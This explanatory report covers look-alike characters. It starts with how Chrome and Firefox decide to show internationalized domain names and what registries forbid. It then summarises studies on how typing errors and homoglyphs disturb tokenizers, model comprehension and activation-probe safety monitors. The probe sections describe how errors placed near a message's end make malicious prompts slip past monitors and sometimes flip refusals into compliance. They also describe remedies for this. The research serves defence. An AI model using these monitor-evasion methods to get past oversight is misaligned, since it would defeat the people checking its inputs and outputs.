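Chrome makes the choice separately for each label, the part of a name between two dots. It converts the label from Punycode to Unicode and displays the result only if the label passes a series of tests. According to Chromium, the browser shows Punycode if the label

- contains a character that UTS 39 restricts or that Chrome's developers have banned;
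- mixes scripts beyond the Highly Restrictive level, with some further limits on Latin;
- mixes number systems, or contains invisible characters or characters in unusual positions;
- consists entirely of letters that resemble those of another script, under an ending not associated with the label's own script;
- consists only of digits and characters that resemble digits;
- matches a pattern that Chrome's developers consider dangerous; or
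- gives the domain the same skeleton as a popular site after the removal of accents, as with googlé.com.

Some look-alikes pass all these tests, as the October 2026 demonstration showed. Chrome's full-page warning about suspicious sites appears if a domain has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or as a site the user has recently visited often. It does not appear if the user already has a history with the suspicious site. Chrome does these checks on the user's device.

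Chrome used to apply the Moderately Restrictive level, which let a name mix Latin with one other script. Some scripts outside East Asia have letters that resemble Latin ones, and Chrome's developers had been adding special rules for them. In *IDN script mixing policy*, Shin proposed that Chrome and Firefox both move to a stricter level. Shin found that the .com registry and the Israeli and Indian rules already prohibited mixtures with Latin, and recalled that the change would affect no .com names. Chromium's developers made the change, which let them drop some of the special rules.

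Mozilla took longer to act on look-alike names written in a single script. Its *IDN Display Algorithm* describes how, before 2012, Firefox displayed IDNs in their own script only under top-level domains whose registries had applied to Mozilla and shown that they had good rules against imitations. This protected users fairly well, but it excluded every IDN under many top-level domains, and many new ones were about to appear. Mozilla then added a script-mixing test for top-level domains it had not approved.

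Gervase Markham, who had set Mozilla's policy of leaving single-script imitations to the registries, defended that policy in the discussion of wvsrk1lx's bug report *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*. Some registries allow look-alike names only if they have the same owner, and he saw no reason to penalize those owners because other registries were careless. He also thought restricting Cyrillic because it resembles Latin would make it a second-class script. He wrote that English speakers would resent the same treatment if Russians had invented the Internet and Latin script had been added later.

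Other participants replied that registries had done a poor job. Jungshik Shin, who was responsible for Chrome's fix, reported that it affected about 2,800 of roughly a million IDNs under .com. Nobody in the discussion knew how many of these were imitations and how many were ordinary words. Several people suggested displaying Cyrillic only to users whose settings included a language that uses it, as Microsoft's Edge then did. Markham objected that the owner of a Russian site could never know which customers would see the site's name as gibberish.

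Mozilla has since adopted much of what it had rejected. In August 2024 its developers told vqrhxw35a, in *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working*, that a fix for the apple.com look-alike was coming. The Mozilla developer sekim (2024) added a similar check for Thai in Firefox 132.

Mozilla's *nsIDNService.cpp*, a file in the source code of Firefox 147, shows how the Cyrillic rule works. Firefox displays Punycode if every Cyrillic letter in a label is on a list of Latin look-alikes, unless the ending is itself Cyrillic or is one of eight endings, such as .ru and .ua, where Cyrillic names are common. A single letter that is not on the list is enough for the label to pass. The rule has these effects on the Russian words for "newspaper" and "litter":

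| Domain | Firefox displays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| газета.com | газета.com | з and т are not on the list |
| сор.com | xn--n1aeb.com | all three letters are on the list |
| сор.ru | сор.ru | .ru is one of the eight endings |
| сор.рф | сор.рф | the ending is Cyrillic |

A legitimate .com site about litter therefore gets an unreadable address. A hidden setting can turn off the Cyrillic check, but few visitors are likely to change it.

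Firefox displays a few other letters only under the domain endings of places that use them most. It displays the Icelandic letters þ and ð only under the domain endings of Iceland and the Faroe Islands, and ə only under Azerbaijan's. It accepts the raised dot of Catalan only under .cat, and only between two l's. If an Icelandic company with þ in its name registers that name under .com, Firefox will therefore display it in Punycode.

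The main difference between the browsers is that Firefox checks only the label and the domain's ending, while Chrome also compares names with those of popular sites. Chrome can therefore catch an imitation of a famous site without treating every similar name as suspect. Firefox's method protects small sites as much as large ones, but it has to reject more harmless names.

### What registries forbid

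Registries can refuse a look-alike name before it goes online. *Internationalized Domain Names in Applications (IDNA)* (Klensin and Freytag, 2025) explains that the technical standards for IDNs make registries responsible for deciding which valid labels to allow under their domain endings.

ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, sets rules for registries in its *Guidelines for the Implementation of Internationalized Domain Names* (2022). Each registry must publish the characters it accepts for each language or script and refuse all others. A label must use a single script, except in languages whose established spelling mixes several. These rules are binding for general endings such as .com, but registries for country endings can treat them as recommendations.

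The rules are much weaker for names written in a single script. ICANN only encourages registries to reduce whole-script confusables and look-alikes within one script. A stronger proposal covered variants, which are labels that a registry's own tables treat as equivalent. It would have required the registry to block them or reserve them for the owner of the original name, but ICANN's board deferred it.

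ICANN (2024) reported that only 754 of 219 million domain names under generic top-level domains might break the guidelines. The low count shows that registries follow the rule against mixing scripts, but it is weak evidence that look-alikes are rare. An imitation of apple.com written entirely in Cyrillic letters complies with the rule, so it would not be among the 754.

A registry can offer stronger protection by using a format that UTS 39 recommends to declare two characters blocked variants. Once someone registers a name, no one else can then register its look-alike. ICANN uses this format for the endings themselves, and its *Root Zone Label Generation Rules for the Cyrillic Script* (2025) are part of that system. ICANN can be strict because new endings are rare and expensive. A registry that applied the same approach to .com would have to decide what to do about existing owners of look-alike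 names.

Even perfect checks by a registry would not stop every imitation, because a registry controls only the names directly under its ending, such as .com. The owner of example.com can create any subdomain without the registry's approval. The guidelines also do not try to rule out every resemblance in advance. ICANN notes that the letter l and the digit 1 can be confused in plain ASCII, and that such cases are usually handled through a dispute procedure based on trademark law.

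### Languages that mix scripts

Japan's registry told ICANN that people there treat their several scripts as one in daily life. Its example was jpドメイン名の登録, "registration of .jp domain name", which contains Latin letters, katakana, Chinese characters and hiragana. The Latin letters make this string mixed-script under UTS 39. To find its restriction level, a program ignores the Latin letters and checks whether a single entry covers the other characters. The entry "Japanese" does, so the string is Highly Restrictive, and it passes the script-mixing tests in Chrome and Firefox.

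This tolerance leaves room for look-alikes within Japanese. A participant in the wvsrk1lx discussion noted that the Chinese character for "mouth" and a common katakana sign are hard to tell apart in most Japanese fonts. Both belong in ordinary Japanese, so no test of scripts can separate them. Firefox does have a special rule for the syllable "he", which looks nearly the same in hiragana and katakana. It displays the name in Punycode if the hiragana version appears next to a katakana sign, or the katakana version next to a hiragana sign.

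Few other languages have such an exception. Kane (2005), who worked for Verisign, the company that runs .com, argued that some former Soviet countries were moving from Cyrillic back to Latin and needed names that combined the two. Neither browser now displays such names in readable form under any domain ending. The Cyrillic and Latin letters that look most alike are also among the most common in both alphabets, so an exception for these countries would have exposed everyone else to look-alike names again.

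The checks seem to affect few legitimate names overall. When Chromium's developers tested an early version of the current system, Chrome displayed Punycode for only 48 of about 200,000 IDNs under .xyz and 3 of 25,000 under .jp. They have since added several checks, including the whole-script rule that affected 2,800 names under .com. Names in Chinese characters are rarely affected, but short Russian words are more at risk because they can easily consist entirely of letters that look Latin.

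Chrome may show a full-page warning even when a company has registered a look-alike domain to protect itself. For example, if a company owns both example.com and éxample.com, Chrome may block visits to the second. Chromium advises the company to redirect the accented address to the main one, which Chrome treats as evidence that the two belong together.

### Why these rules do not carry over to running text

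A domain name is short, and if it fails the tests above, its owner can choose another. Much ordinary text would also fail them. For example, "β-carotene" combines Greek and Latin letters, and the Russian word SMS-сообщение ("text message") combines Latin and Cyrillic. Under UTS 39, both are only Minimally Restrictive, the same level as the half-Cyrillic imitation of "Circle". If a program tested a whole message, any Russian text that mentioned an English brand would also count as mixed-script.

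Invisible characters are another problem. The skeleton algorithm deletes them, and identifiers can usually do without them, but some languages need them in ordinary writing, so a filter that deleted them all would damage legitimate text. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "names of", but means "a letter" when an invisible character keeps two of its letters from joining. The usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala also contains an invisible joiner, and removing it spoils the shape of the first word.

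Identifiers can also be compared with a list of originals, such as Chrome's list of popular sites or a registry's list of existing names. Sentences have no such list, and a skeleton doesn't show which word the writer meant. A filter that looks for the English word "cop" by comparing skeletons will find a disguised "cop" in an English message, but it will also match "сор", the Russian word for "litter". Limiting the search to words that mix scripts would avoid this false alarm, but would miss a disguise written entirely in Cyrillic.

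Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in an address bar than in ordinary text. When Chrome or Firefox shows a legitimate name in Punycode, the name is hard to read but the link still works. If a program replaces the letters in a message with their prototypes, it changes the text that the reader receives, and even plain English words such as "modern" come out misspelled.

UTS 39 makes this distinction within a single email address. In "Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>, the part just before the @, joe31834, must be in NFKC, use one number system and stay within a chosen restriction level. The quoted name is closer to ordinary text, so its rules are much looser. It must be in NFC and can't contain long stacks of accents or most of the invisible characters that control text direction, but it may mix scripts freely and include emoji.

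## What do altered characters do to text classifiers and activation probes?

A look-alike letter or a typing error rarely stops a person from understanding a message, but it changes the tokens that a language model receives. Large models often work out the intended words from context, though a monitor may still fail on the same text. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a few ordinary typing errors near the end of a message raised a probe's miss rate on malicious messages from 2.6 to 14.6 percent.

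### How one character changes the tokens

Most current language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. To build the tokenizer, a program splits a large collection of text into bytes, the basic units of computer storage. It merges the most frequent pair of neighboring units into a new token, then repeats this step thousands of times. The finished tokenizer splits new text into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

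If the merges include c + a → ca and then ca + t → cat, the word "cat" becomes a single token. If the a is Cyrillic, neither merge applies, because both involve the Latin letter, and the model receives c, а and t separately. Unlike the token "cat", this sequence was uncommon in the model's training data.

A typing error can have the same effect. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, compared how several tokenizers split "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro":

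| Tokenizer | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

ByT5 uses single bytes as tokens, so the error only changes the order of two familiar tokens. The other three have a token for the whole word, and the error causes the word to be split into tokens that have little to do with doctors.

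Some tokenizers replace text they can't handle with a marker for "unknown", so the model can only infer its meaning from the surrounding words. The tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, does this to the correctly spelled Turkish word ineğin ("the cow's") but splits the misspelling inekin into ordinary tokens.

An error can also cause wrong answers without splitting a word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Both words have their own tokens, but the change made 6 of 14 models answer incorrectly.

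Look-alike characters can badly impair classifiers that work only from the text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) found that these characters reduced the rate at which a detector caught AI-written text from 100 to 59 percent, probably because they turned common tokens into rare or unknown ones.

### Do models still understand altered text?

Unusual tokens do surprisingly little harm by themselves. Zheng and colleagues changed where the tokenizer divided a text without changing any of its characters. With random divisions, Qwen-2.5-7B kept an average of 93.4 percent of its normal performance across 20 benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 percent. With every character as a separate token, they kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent respectively. Llama also became better at counting the letters in a word, perhaps because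 it received them one by one.

A homoglyph also changes the character itself. To measure the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers. They then asked each model 40 basic questions in English, such as what the capital of France is. Homoglyphs reduced accuracy by an average of 11 percent, from roughly 95 to 85 percent correct. The relative loss ranged from 3 to 28 percent depending on the tokenizer, but the ranking of individual tokenizers is uncertain because the test had so few questions.

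Other languages have their own vulnerabilities. Stray invisible characters reduced the same models' accuracy by 24 percent in Farsi but had no effect in Chinese, probably because Farsi spelling uses some of these characters. In Korean, software combines typed letters into syllables, most of which have their own code points, so one wrong key can turn 강 ("river") into 감 ("persimmon"), which has a different code point. Such errors consistently lowered models' accuracy, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026).

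Leading commercial models seem to handle altered characters better. In *The new DDoS*, the blogger paultendo describes a small, informal test that sent more than 130 requests to four models, and reports that the most advanced ones interpreted the text correctly despite every look-alike substitution.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) set a much harder task in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They inserted an invisible character after every character of a school mathematics problem to discourage cheating in online exams. A student sees a normal question, but a chatbot given a copy also receives the extra characters. For comparison, they gave some models the original problems with each character as a separate token.

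| Model | Original text | One token per character | Added invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | not tested | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 10.0% |

Splitting the text into single characters lowered Llama's score by about 5 points, while the invisible characters lowered it by more than 80, so the extra characters evidently did much more harm than the unusual tokens. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons in writing before it answers, lost only 6 points. Qwen also did better when it reasoned this way, answering 57.5 percent correctly instead of 43.4 percent.

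Small models had trouble even without the invisible characters. The smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent with one token per character. This could be a problem for safety classifiers, because developers have good reason to keep them small and cheap to run. A chat model may understand an altered request that its classifier does not.

Models sometimes recover the altered text by writing out a cleaned version. Qwen did this in 67 percent of its replies, though not always correctly. It solved about half of those problems, compared with a third of the rest. Llama wrote out the text in only 5 percent of its replies, but its accuracy rose from 10.0 to 50.8 percent after Zhuo and colleagues showed it one example of how to do so.

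Many probes use the activation at the end of the prompt. If a model decodes a message only while writing the reply, that activation may not reflect the message's meaning. Zhuo and colleagues found signs that some of the decoding happens earlier, though they didn't test this directly. The models wrote whole words instead of copying one letter at a time, and some parts of the network gave most of their weight to the real characters.

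A bad answer doesn't prove that a model failed to understand the text. Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction training gave garbled but sometimes on-topic replies to text split into single characters. For example, one model's reply to a message about hosting guests began "I aam glade tio hear".

Some apparent understanding also comes from memory. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini could usually interpret textbook problems correctly despite homoglyphs. The models even supplied an important word that the researchers had left out, so they probably knew the problems already. But when the researchers changed a problem slightly and altered a digit, a model could solve the textbook version instead. In one case a person would have read "6-gallon jug",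 but Gemini solved the well-known puzzle about an 8-gallon jug. Context helps a model recover an altered word, but it often isn't enough to identify the intended number. The researchers kept trying new versions until the models failed, so their results don't show how common such mistakes are.

### How far the effect of a typing error reaches

David and colleagues at the security company Zenity examined how typing errors change activations. They gave 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words to the models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard and compared the activations with and without the error. To keep the comparison simple, they used only errors that left the number of tokens unchanged.

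The errors changed the direction of an activation but hardly changed its length. The angle θ between the original activation x and the altered activation x′ follows from

cos θ = (x · x′) / (|x| |x′|)

where |x| is the length of x. At the token with the error, the average angle was between 43 and 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer. For comparison, Llama's final activations for two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average.

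The angle θ between two activations limits how much a linear probe's score can change. If both activations have length R, the distance between them is 2R sin(θ/2). The score w · h + b can change by at most this distance multiplied by the length of w. An angle of 50 degrees gives a distance of 0.85R, while an angle of 5 degrees gives 0.09R, about a tenth as much. How close the change comes to the maximum depends on the direction in which the activation moves.

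These models compute a token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so an error can affect only what comes after it. Within about ten tokens, the effect fell below 15 percent of its original size in all four layers tested in Llama, and in the deepest layer tested in the other two models. A second error raised it again, to nearly twice the level a single error would have produced.

Errors matter most when they are close to the token that a probe uses. In Llama, a wrong letter ten tokens before the end of the message changed the final activation by 4.7 degrees, and a missing space at the same distance changed it by 3.4 degrees. Replacing a final question mark with a period changed it by 7.9 degrees, and a more unusual final character changed it by 26.4 degrees.

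### More missed messages, almost the same AUROC

To measure the effect on a monitor, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama's activations at the last token of the user's message. They used 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious, including prompt injections, scams, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They trained the probe on texts with no added errors and tested it on messages with an average of 3.3 small changes near the end, such as a wrong letter, a misplaced capital or the wrong punctuation.

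| Measure | Original messages | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The probe missed more than five times as many malicious messages at a 1 percent false positive rate, although its AUROC barely changed. This can happen because AUROC compares malicious messages with all the harmless ones, while the threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate depends only on the highest-scoring harmless ones.

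Suppose that 12 of every 100 malicious messages originally score higher than all the harmless ones, and that typing errors lower their scores until they beat only 95.5 percent. All 12 are now below the threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate. But each of them still wins 95.5 percent of its comparisons, so the AUROC falls by only

0.12 × 0.045 = 0.0054

The measured fall was 0.0055. The real scores followed a pattern similar to the simplified example. The typical malicious message kept almost the same score, while the worst-affected 5 percent lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold that allowed 5 percent false positives still caught most of the messages that had fallen below a stricter threshold.

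Resetting the threshold doesn't recover the loss. The 85.4 percent figure already uses a threshold set to allow 1 percent false positives on the altered messages, so the probe itself had become worse at separating the most suspicious messages from the rest.

The models usually interpreted prompts correctly despite the errors. David and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare 594 pairs of replies to prompts with and without errors. It rated the models' interpretation of the request as the same in 94.6 percent of pairs, but the replies as equivalent in only 76.6 percent, mainly because half of the tests had a typing error in every second word. Among 294 pairs with malicious requests, the errors changed the decision to refuse or comply in 27, including 15 in which the model complied instead of refusing. Frequent typing errors can therefore weaken a model's own refusals as well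 as its monitor.

### Errors near the end and errors throughout

David and colleagues compared five probe designs on the two kinds of altered text, again using Llama. The numbers below are changes in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

| Probe | Activations it uses | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean linear | Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
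| MLP | Whole message, with equal weights | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | Whole message, with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | Strongest signals in the whole message | −0.5 | −3.9 |

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. The MLP probe applies one to the activation at each token and averages the results.

When the errors were near the end, every probe that combined several tokens lost less than 1 point, because most of the activations were still close to normal. An MLP that used only the last token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe at that position, so using a more powerful classifier there didn't help.

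Errors in every second word left far fewer normal activations. The MLP probe weights damaged and normal activations equally, and it lost 16.8 points. The attention and MultiMax probes can rely on the tokens with the clearest evidence, which probably explains why they lost less than 4 points. Their losses varied by more than a point between rounds of testing, so their small advantage over averaging the last 16 tokens may be due to chance.

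The linear probe's performance fell less when every second word in the message had an error than when a few errors came near the end. One likely reason is that the errors in every second word were all wrong letters, which left the final punctuation intact.

### Measuring later or training on errors

A developer who wants to keep a simple linear probe has two other options. One, which David and colleagues tried, is to add about 30 neutral tokens after the user's message and take the activation at the end of them, when the effect of any typing error has mostly faded. The system can reuse the model's calculations for the message, which are stored in a KV cache, and it then discards the added tokens so they don't affect the reply.

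They also tried training the probe on messages with random combinations of similar errors, while keeping the point of measurement the same. Both remedies require training a new probe.

| Linear probe | TPR at 1% FPR, original | With errors near the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Trained on altered text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Measured after added tokens | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

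Measuring later worked better and also improved detection in the original messages. It doesn't require the developer to predict which errors people will make. The extra tokens added less than 4 milliseconds when the system processed one message at a time, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when it processed 32 together.

Training a new probe on altered text was less effective, recovering 8.4 of the 12 lost points. The new probe used the activation at the same token as the original, so much of the signal was still there and the original probe had failed to detect it.

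The figures for both remedies come from tests with errors near the end of the message. The added tokens may help less when errors are spread across the message, because they then follow text that is damaged throughout.

### A larger loss on unseen datasets

In the tests so far, the probe had trained on other messages from the same 29 datasets as the test messages. David and colleagues also trained it on 28 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. Seven datasets contained enough malicious and harmless messages to calculate TPR at 1% FPR. TPR averaged only 38.9% across those seven, even without added typing errors.

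This average covers fewer datasets than the original 97.4 percent, so the two are not exactly comparable, but the gap is much larger than the 12 points lost to typing errors. At its standard threshold, the probe also falsely flagged more than 99 percent of the harmless conversations about using software tools in one dataset it had not seen in training. David and colleagues conclude that their probes had learned a mixture of malicious intent and the style of particular datasets.

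Typing errors lowered the average by another 3.5 points, to 35.4 percent. The probe already caught almost nothing on some datasets, so this smaller loss doesn't mean it had become more robust. On the two datasets where it still worked well, the errors reduced its detection rate from 82.4 to 71.2 percent and from 93.5 to 85.4 percent.

Measuring after the added tokens raised the average for unaltered messages from 38.9 to 47.2 percent. But typing errors then lowered the average by 4.5 points, slightly more than they did without this method. The method therefore did not reduce the loss on unfamiliar datasets, although it had nearly eliminated it on familiar ones.

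### Would homoglyphs have the same effect?

No published study appears to test activation probes specifically on homoglyphs. David and colleagues tested only typing errors, with probes trained on one layer of one model. They cite an earlier study by Yu and colleagues in which deliberately changing characters in harmful words lowered probe accuracy from about 95 to 80 percent on four open models. They don't specify which characters changed, so some may have been homoglyphs.

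Homoglyphs may be no worse than typing errors if the model recovers the word equally well in both cases. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, models lost 11 percent of their accuracy in English when the text contained homoglyphs and 14 percent when it contained spelling mistakes. The two might then have about the same effect on a probe that uses activations from several tokens later.

But a homoglyph often splits a word into more tokens, and David and colleagues excluded errors that do this when they measured the angles. Typing errors are common in ordinary text, and so presumably in training data, while words that mix alphabets are rare. Homoglyphs can also occur throughout a message, and even the best of the five probes lost nearly 4 points when typing errors were that widespread.

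An experiment with invisible characters suggests how activations change when the whole text is altered. Zhuo and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between Qwen's activations for the original and altered problems was above 0.6 in most layers. In the one problem they tracked from start to finish, the similarity fell as the text got longer. The effect seemed to accumulate, whereas the effect of a single typing error fades after a few words.

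## Do a model's internal features stay the same when the script changes?

Two studies from spring 2026 seem to give opposite answers, but their results are probably compatible because the researchers counted different things. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a nearly separate set of units in a model. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found that a Serbian sentence activates largely the same SAE features in Latin and Cyrillic. If a change of script replaced everything a model represents, a monitor trained on one script would have nothing to detect in another.

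### Jaccard overlap

Both studies compare sets of features or neurons using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of members two sets share divided by the number of members in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If a sentence activates 15 features in each of two scripts, and 12 of them are the same, there are 15 + 15 − 12 = 18 different features, so the overlap is 12/18, or 0.67.

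If two scripts each activate 15 features and have 12 in common, the Jaccard overlap (J) is 12/18, or 0.67. This is lower than the share of features that survive the change of script, which is 12/15, or 80 percent. For two sets of equal size, the surviving share is 2J/(1 + J), so an overlap of 0.3 means that 46 percent of the features survive, and an overlap of 0.58 means that 73 percent do.

Even unrelated sentences share some features, perhaps because they are in the same language or end with the same punctuation. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for unrelated sentences as a comparison. Jaccard overlap also ignores how strongly a feature fires, so a feature that fires at half its usual strength still counts as shared.

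### Units that track a language

Verma and colleagues looked for units that a model uses mainly for particular languages. A unit could be an SAE feature or a neuron. A neuron is a single number that a layer computes on the way to its output. They used the same 997 sentences in 11 languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, with English and Spanish for comparison. They used a standard software library to make two romanized versions, one with accents and one without.

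For each unit, they measured the share of tokens on which it was active in each language. They scaled these shares to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

With four languages, a unit that is active on 40 percent of the tokens in every language has p = 0.25 for each, so its entropy is H = 1.39. A unit that is active on 60 percent of Hindi tokens but only 2 percent of tokens in each of the other three languages has p = 0.91 for Hindi and 0.03 for each of the others, so H = 0.40. Low entropy means the unit is associated with one language or a few.

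The researchers discarded neurons that were rarely active, then kept the 1 percent with the lowest entropy. They considered an SAE feature only if it was active in at least 98 percent of the examples in some language. They made separate lists for the original script and each romanized version, then compared the lists.

The overlap between the original and romanized lists was typically below 0.3, and only Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, had a higher overlap. The romanized lists had almost no overlap with the English ones, so the model was not treating romanized Hindi as English. Even removing the accents from romanized text changed much of the list. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the lists much less, leaving an overlap of about 0.6, so the lists are not equally sensitive to every change.

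Most of these results come from two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. To check whether the split arose only because small models understand romanized text poorly, the researchers repeated the main tests on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They also had the models translate both versions into English and scored each translation by its similarity to a correct one.

| Language | Llama-3-8B, original script | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, original script | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
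|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the split is a lasting trait of these models rather than a failure of understanding. The Russian results support this, because the larger models translated Russian nearly as well from Latin letters as from Cyrillic and the lists still differed. But the Japanese results don't, because both models evidently understood little of the romanized text. The average overlap also rose from about 0.11 in the small Llama model to 0.25 in the larger one, so better understanding may bring the two lists closer.

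The researchers also tested what the neurons do by replacing their activity with average values from English text. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activity of neurons specific to Devanagari Hindi raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Hindi almost eightfold. Replacing the activity of neurons that appear on both Hindi lists raised it by only 6 percent. The smallest model often continued a Hindi text in fluent English after the change. The script-specific neurons therefore seem to help determine which language and script the model writes in.

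### The same sentence in two Serbian scripts

Serbian is a good test because its two scripts convert exactly and people use both, though an estimated 70 percent of Serbian web text is in Latin letters. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a word have different tokens, so any similarity between their activations has to come from what the model has learned.

Karne used only 30 sets of sentences, each with a sentence of 7 to 13 words, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all in English and both Serbian scripts. Google Translate produced the Serbian, and a language model checked it. Karne recorded which of 65,536 SAE features were active at the last token in three or four layers of each of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

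| Sentences compared | Smallest model | Largest model | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, same Serbian script | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

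On average, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Shared punctuation can't easily explain this gap. If the sentences ended in a period, having the same last token would raise the overlap for unrelated sentences too.

The gap grew from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the largest. The smallest model's overlap of 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes the same sentence in another script.

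Karne also concludes that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does. This is true on average and in the three largest models. In the smallest model, paraphrasing altered the features less, and in the 1-billion-parameter model the two effects were about equal.

With so few sentences, the difference between 0.58 and 0.54 could easily be due to chance. The much larger gap between identical and unrelated sentences is less likely to be. Karne found this gap again in a later study that used 300 sentences and a different set of SAEs, where the overlap between scripts averaged 0.73 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

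### Why both results can be true

The most likely explanation is that Verma and colleagues compared only units that track a language, while Karne compared every feature that a sentence activated. In the earlier example, a sentence had 15 active features in each script. If the 12 shared features represent its meaning and grammar, and the other three in each script respond to the script itself, Karne's method would give an overlap of 12/18, or 0.67. For the same model and sentence, a method that first selected the script features would compare three features with three different ones and find an overlap of 0/6, or zero.

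The way the SAE features were chosen makes this explanation more plausible. A feature that fires in 98 percent of Hindi sentences can't represent a particular subject such as skiing or tax, because few of the sentences are about it. The selection therefore excluded most of the features that would be useful to a safety monitor.

Selection also lowers the overlap between languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used the same entropy measure and found that the selected neurons overlapped less across languages than a baseline set. The paper compared languages, not scripts, but selection could lower the overlap between scripts too. A unit's entropy also depends on every language in the test. If romanized Russian began to activate a Hindi unit, the unit could drop off the Hindi list even though its response to Hindi had not changed.

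Another possible explanation is that romanized text is unnatural. Karne's later paper calls it largely synthetic, while both Serbian scripts are in everyday use. That description is too broad for Hindi. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study in which 93 percent of native Hindi speakers' social media posts were in Latin letters and 3 percent in Devanagari.

But people don't spell romanized Hindi the way software does. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a speech recognition model wrote the Hindi for "which means" as *jiska matlab*, close to its pronunciation, while a rule-based program wrote *jisakaa matalab*. A language model has probably processed far more text like the first version. Unfamiliar spelling may explain part of the low overlap, but probably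 not all of it, since the split remained in Russian even where the models understood the romanized text well.

The studies also used different models and measured different parts of them. Size alone can't explain the disagreement, because Karne found an overlap of 0.54 in a 1-billion-parameter model, about the size of the one in which Verma and colleagues found 0.11. The model family is also an unlikely cause, because Karne later found the same general pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The place of measurement could still matter, since Verma and colleagues studied what one component of each layer contributes, averaged over many tokens, while Karne's later study used the full activation at the last token.

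Neither group applied its own method to the other's sentences. The best available check is *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025), a study of romanized text in a version of Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in which Verma and colleagues found the split. Saji and colleagues asked the model to translate a Hindi word, such as the word for "elephant", into Italian. They then copied the activations for that word into a second run, in which the model was translating a different word, such as "sun", from Malayalam into Italian. When they copied the activations from early enough layers, the model produced the Italian for "elephant" instead of "sun".

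This worked almost equally well whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or Latin letters. Averaging activations from several Indian languages gave similar results. Later layers could evidently use the meaning from either script, even though the language-associated units differed. This is good evidence for the first explanation, but it comes from simple words in prompts with five worked examples, which are much easier than ordinary messages.

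### Where in the model the script matters

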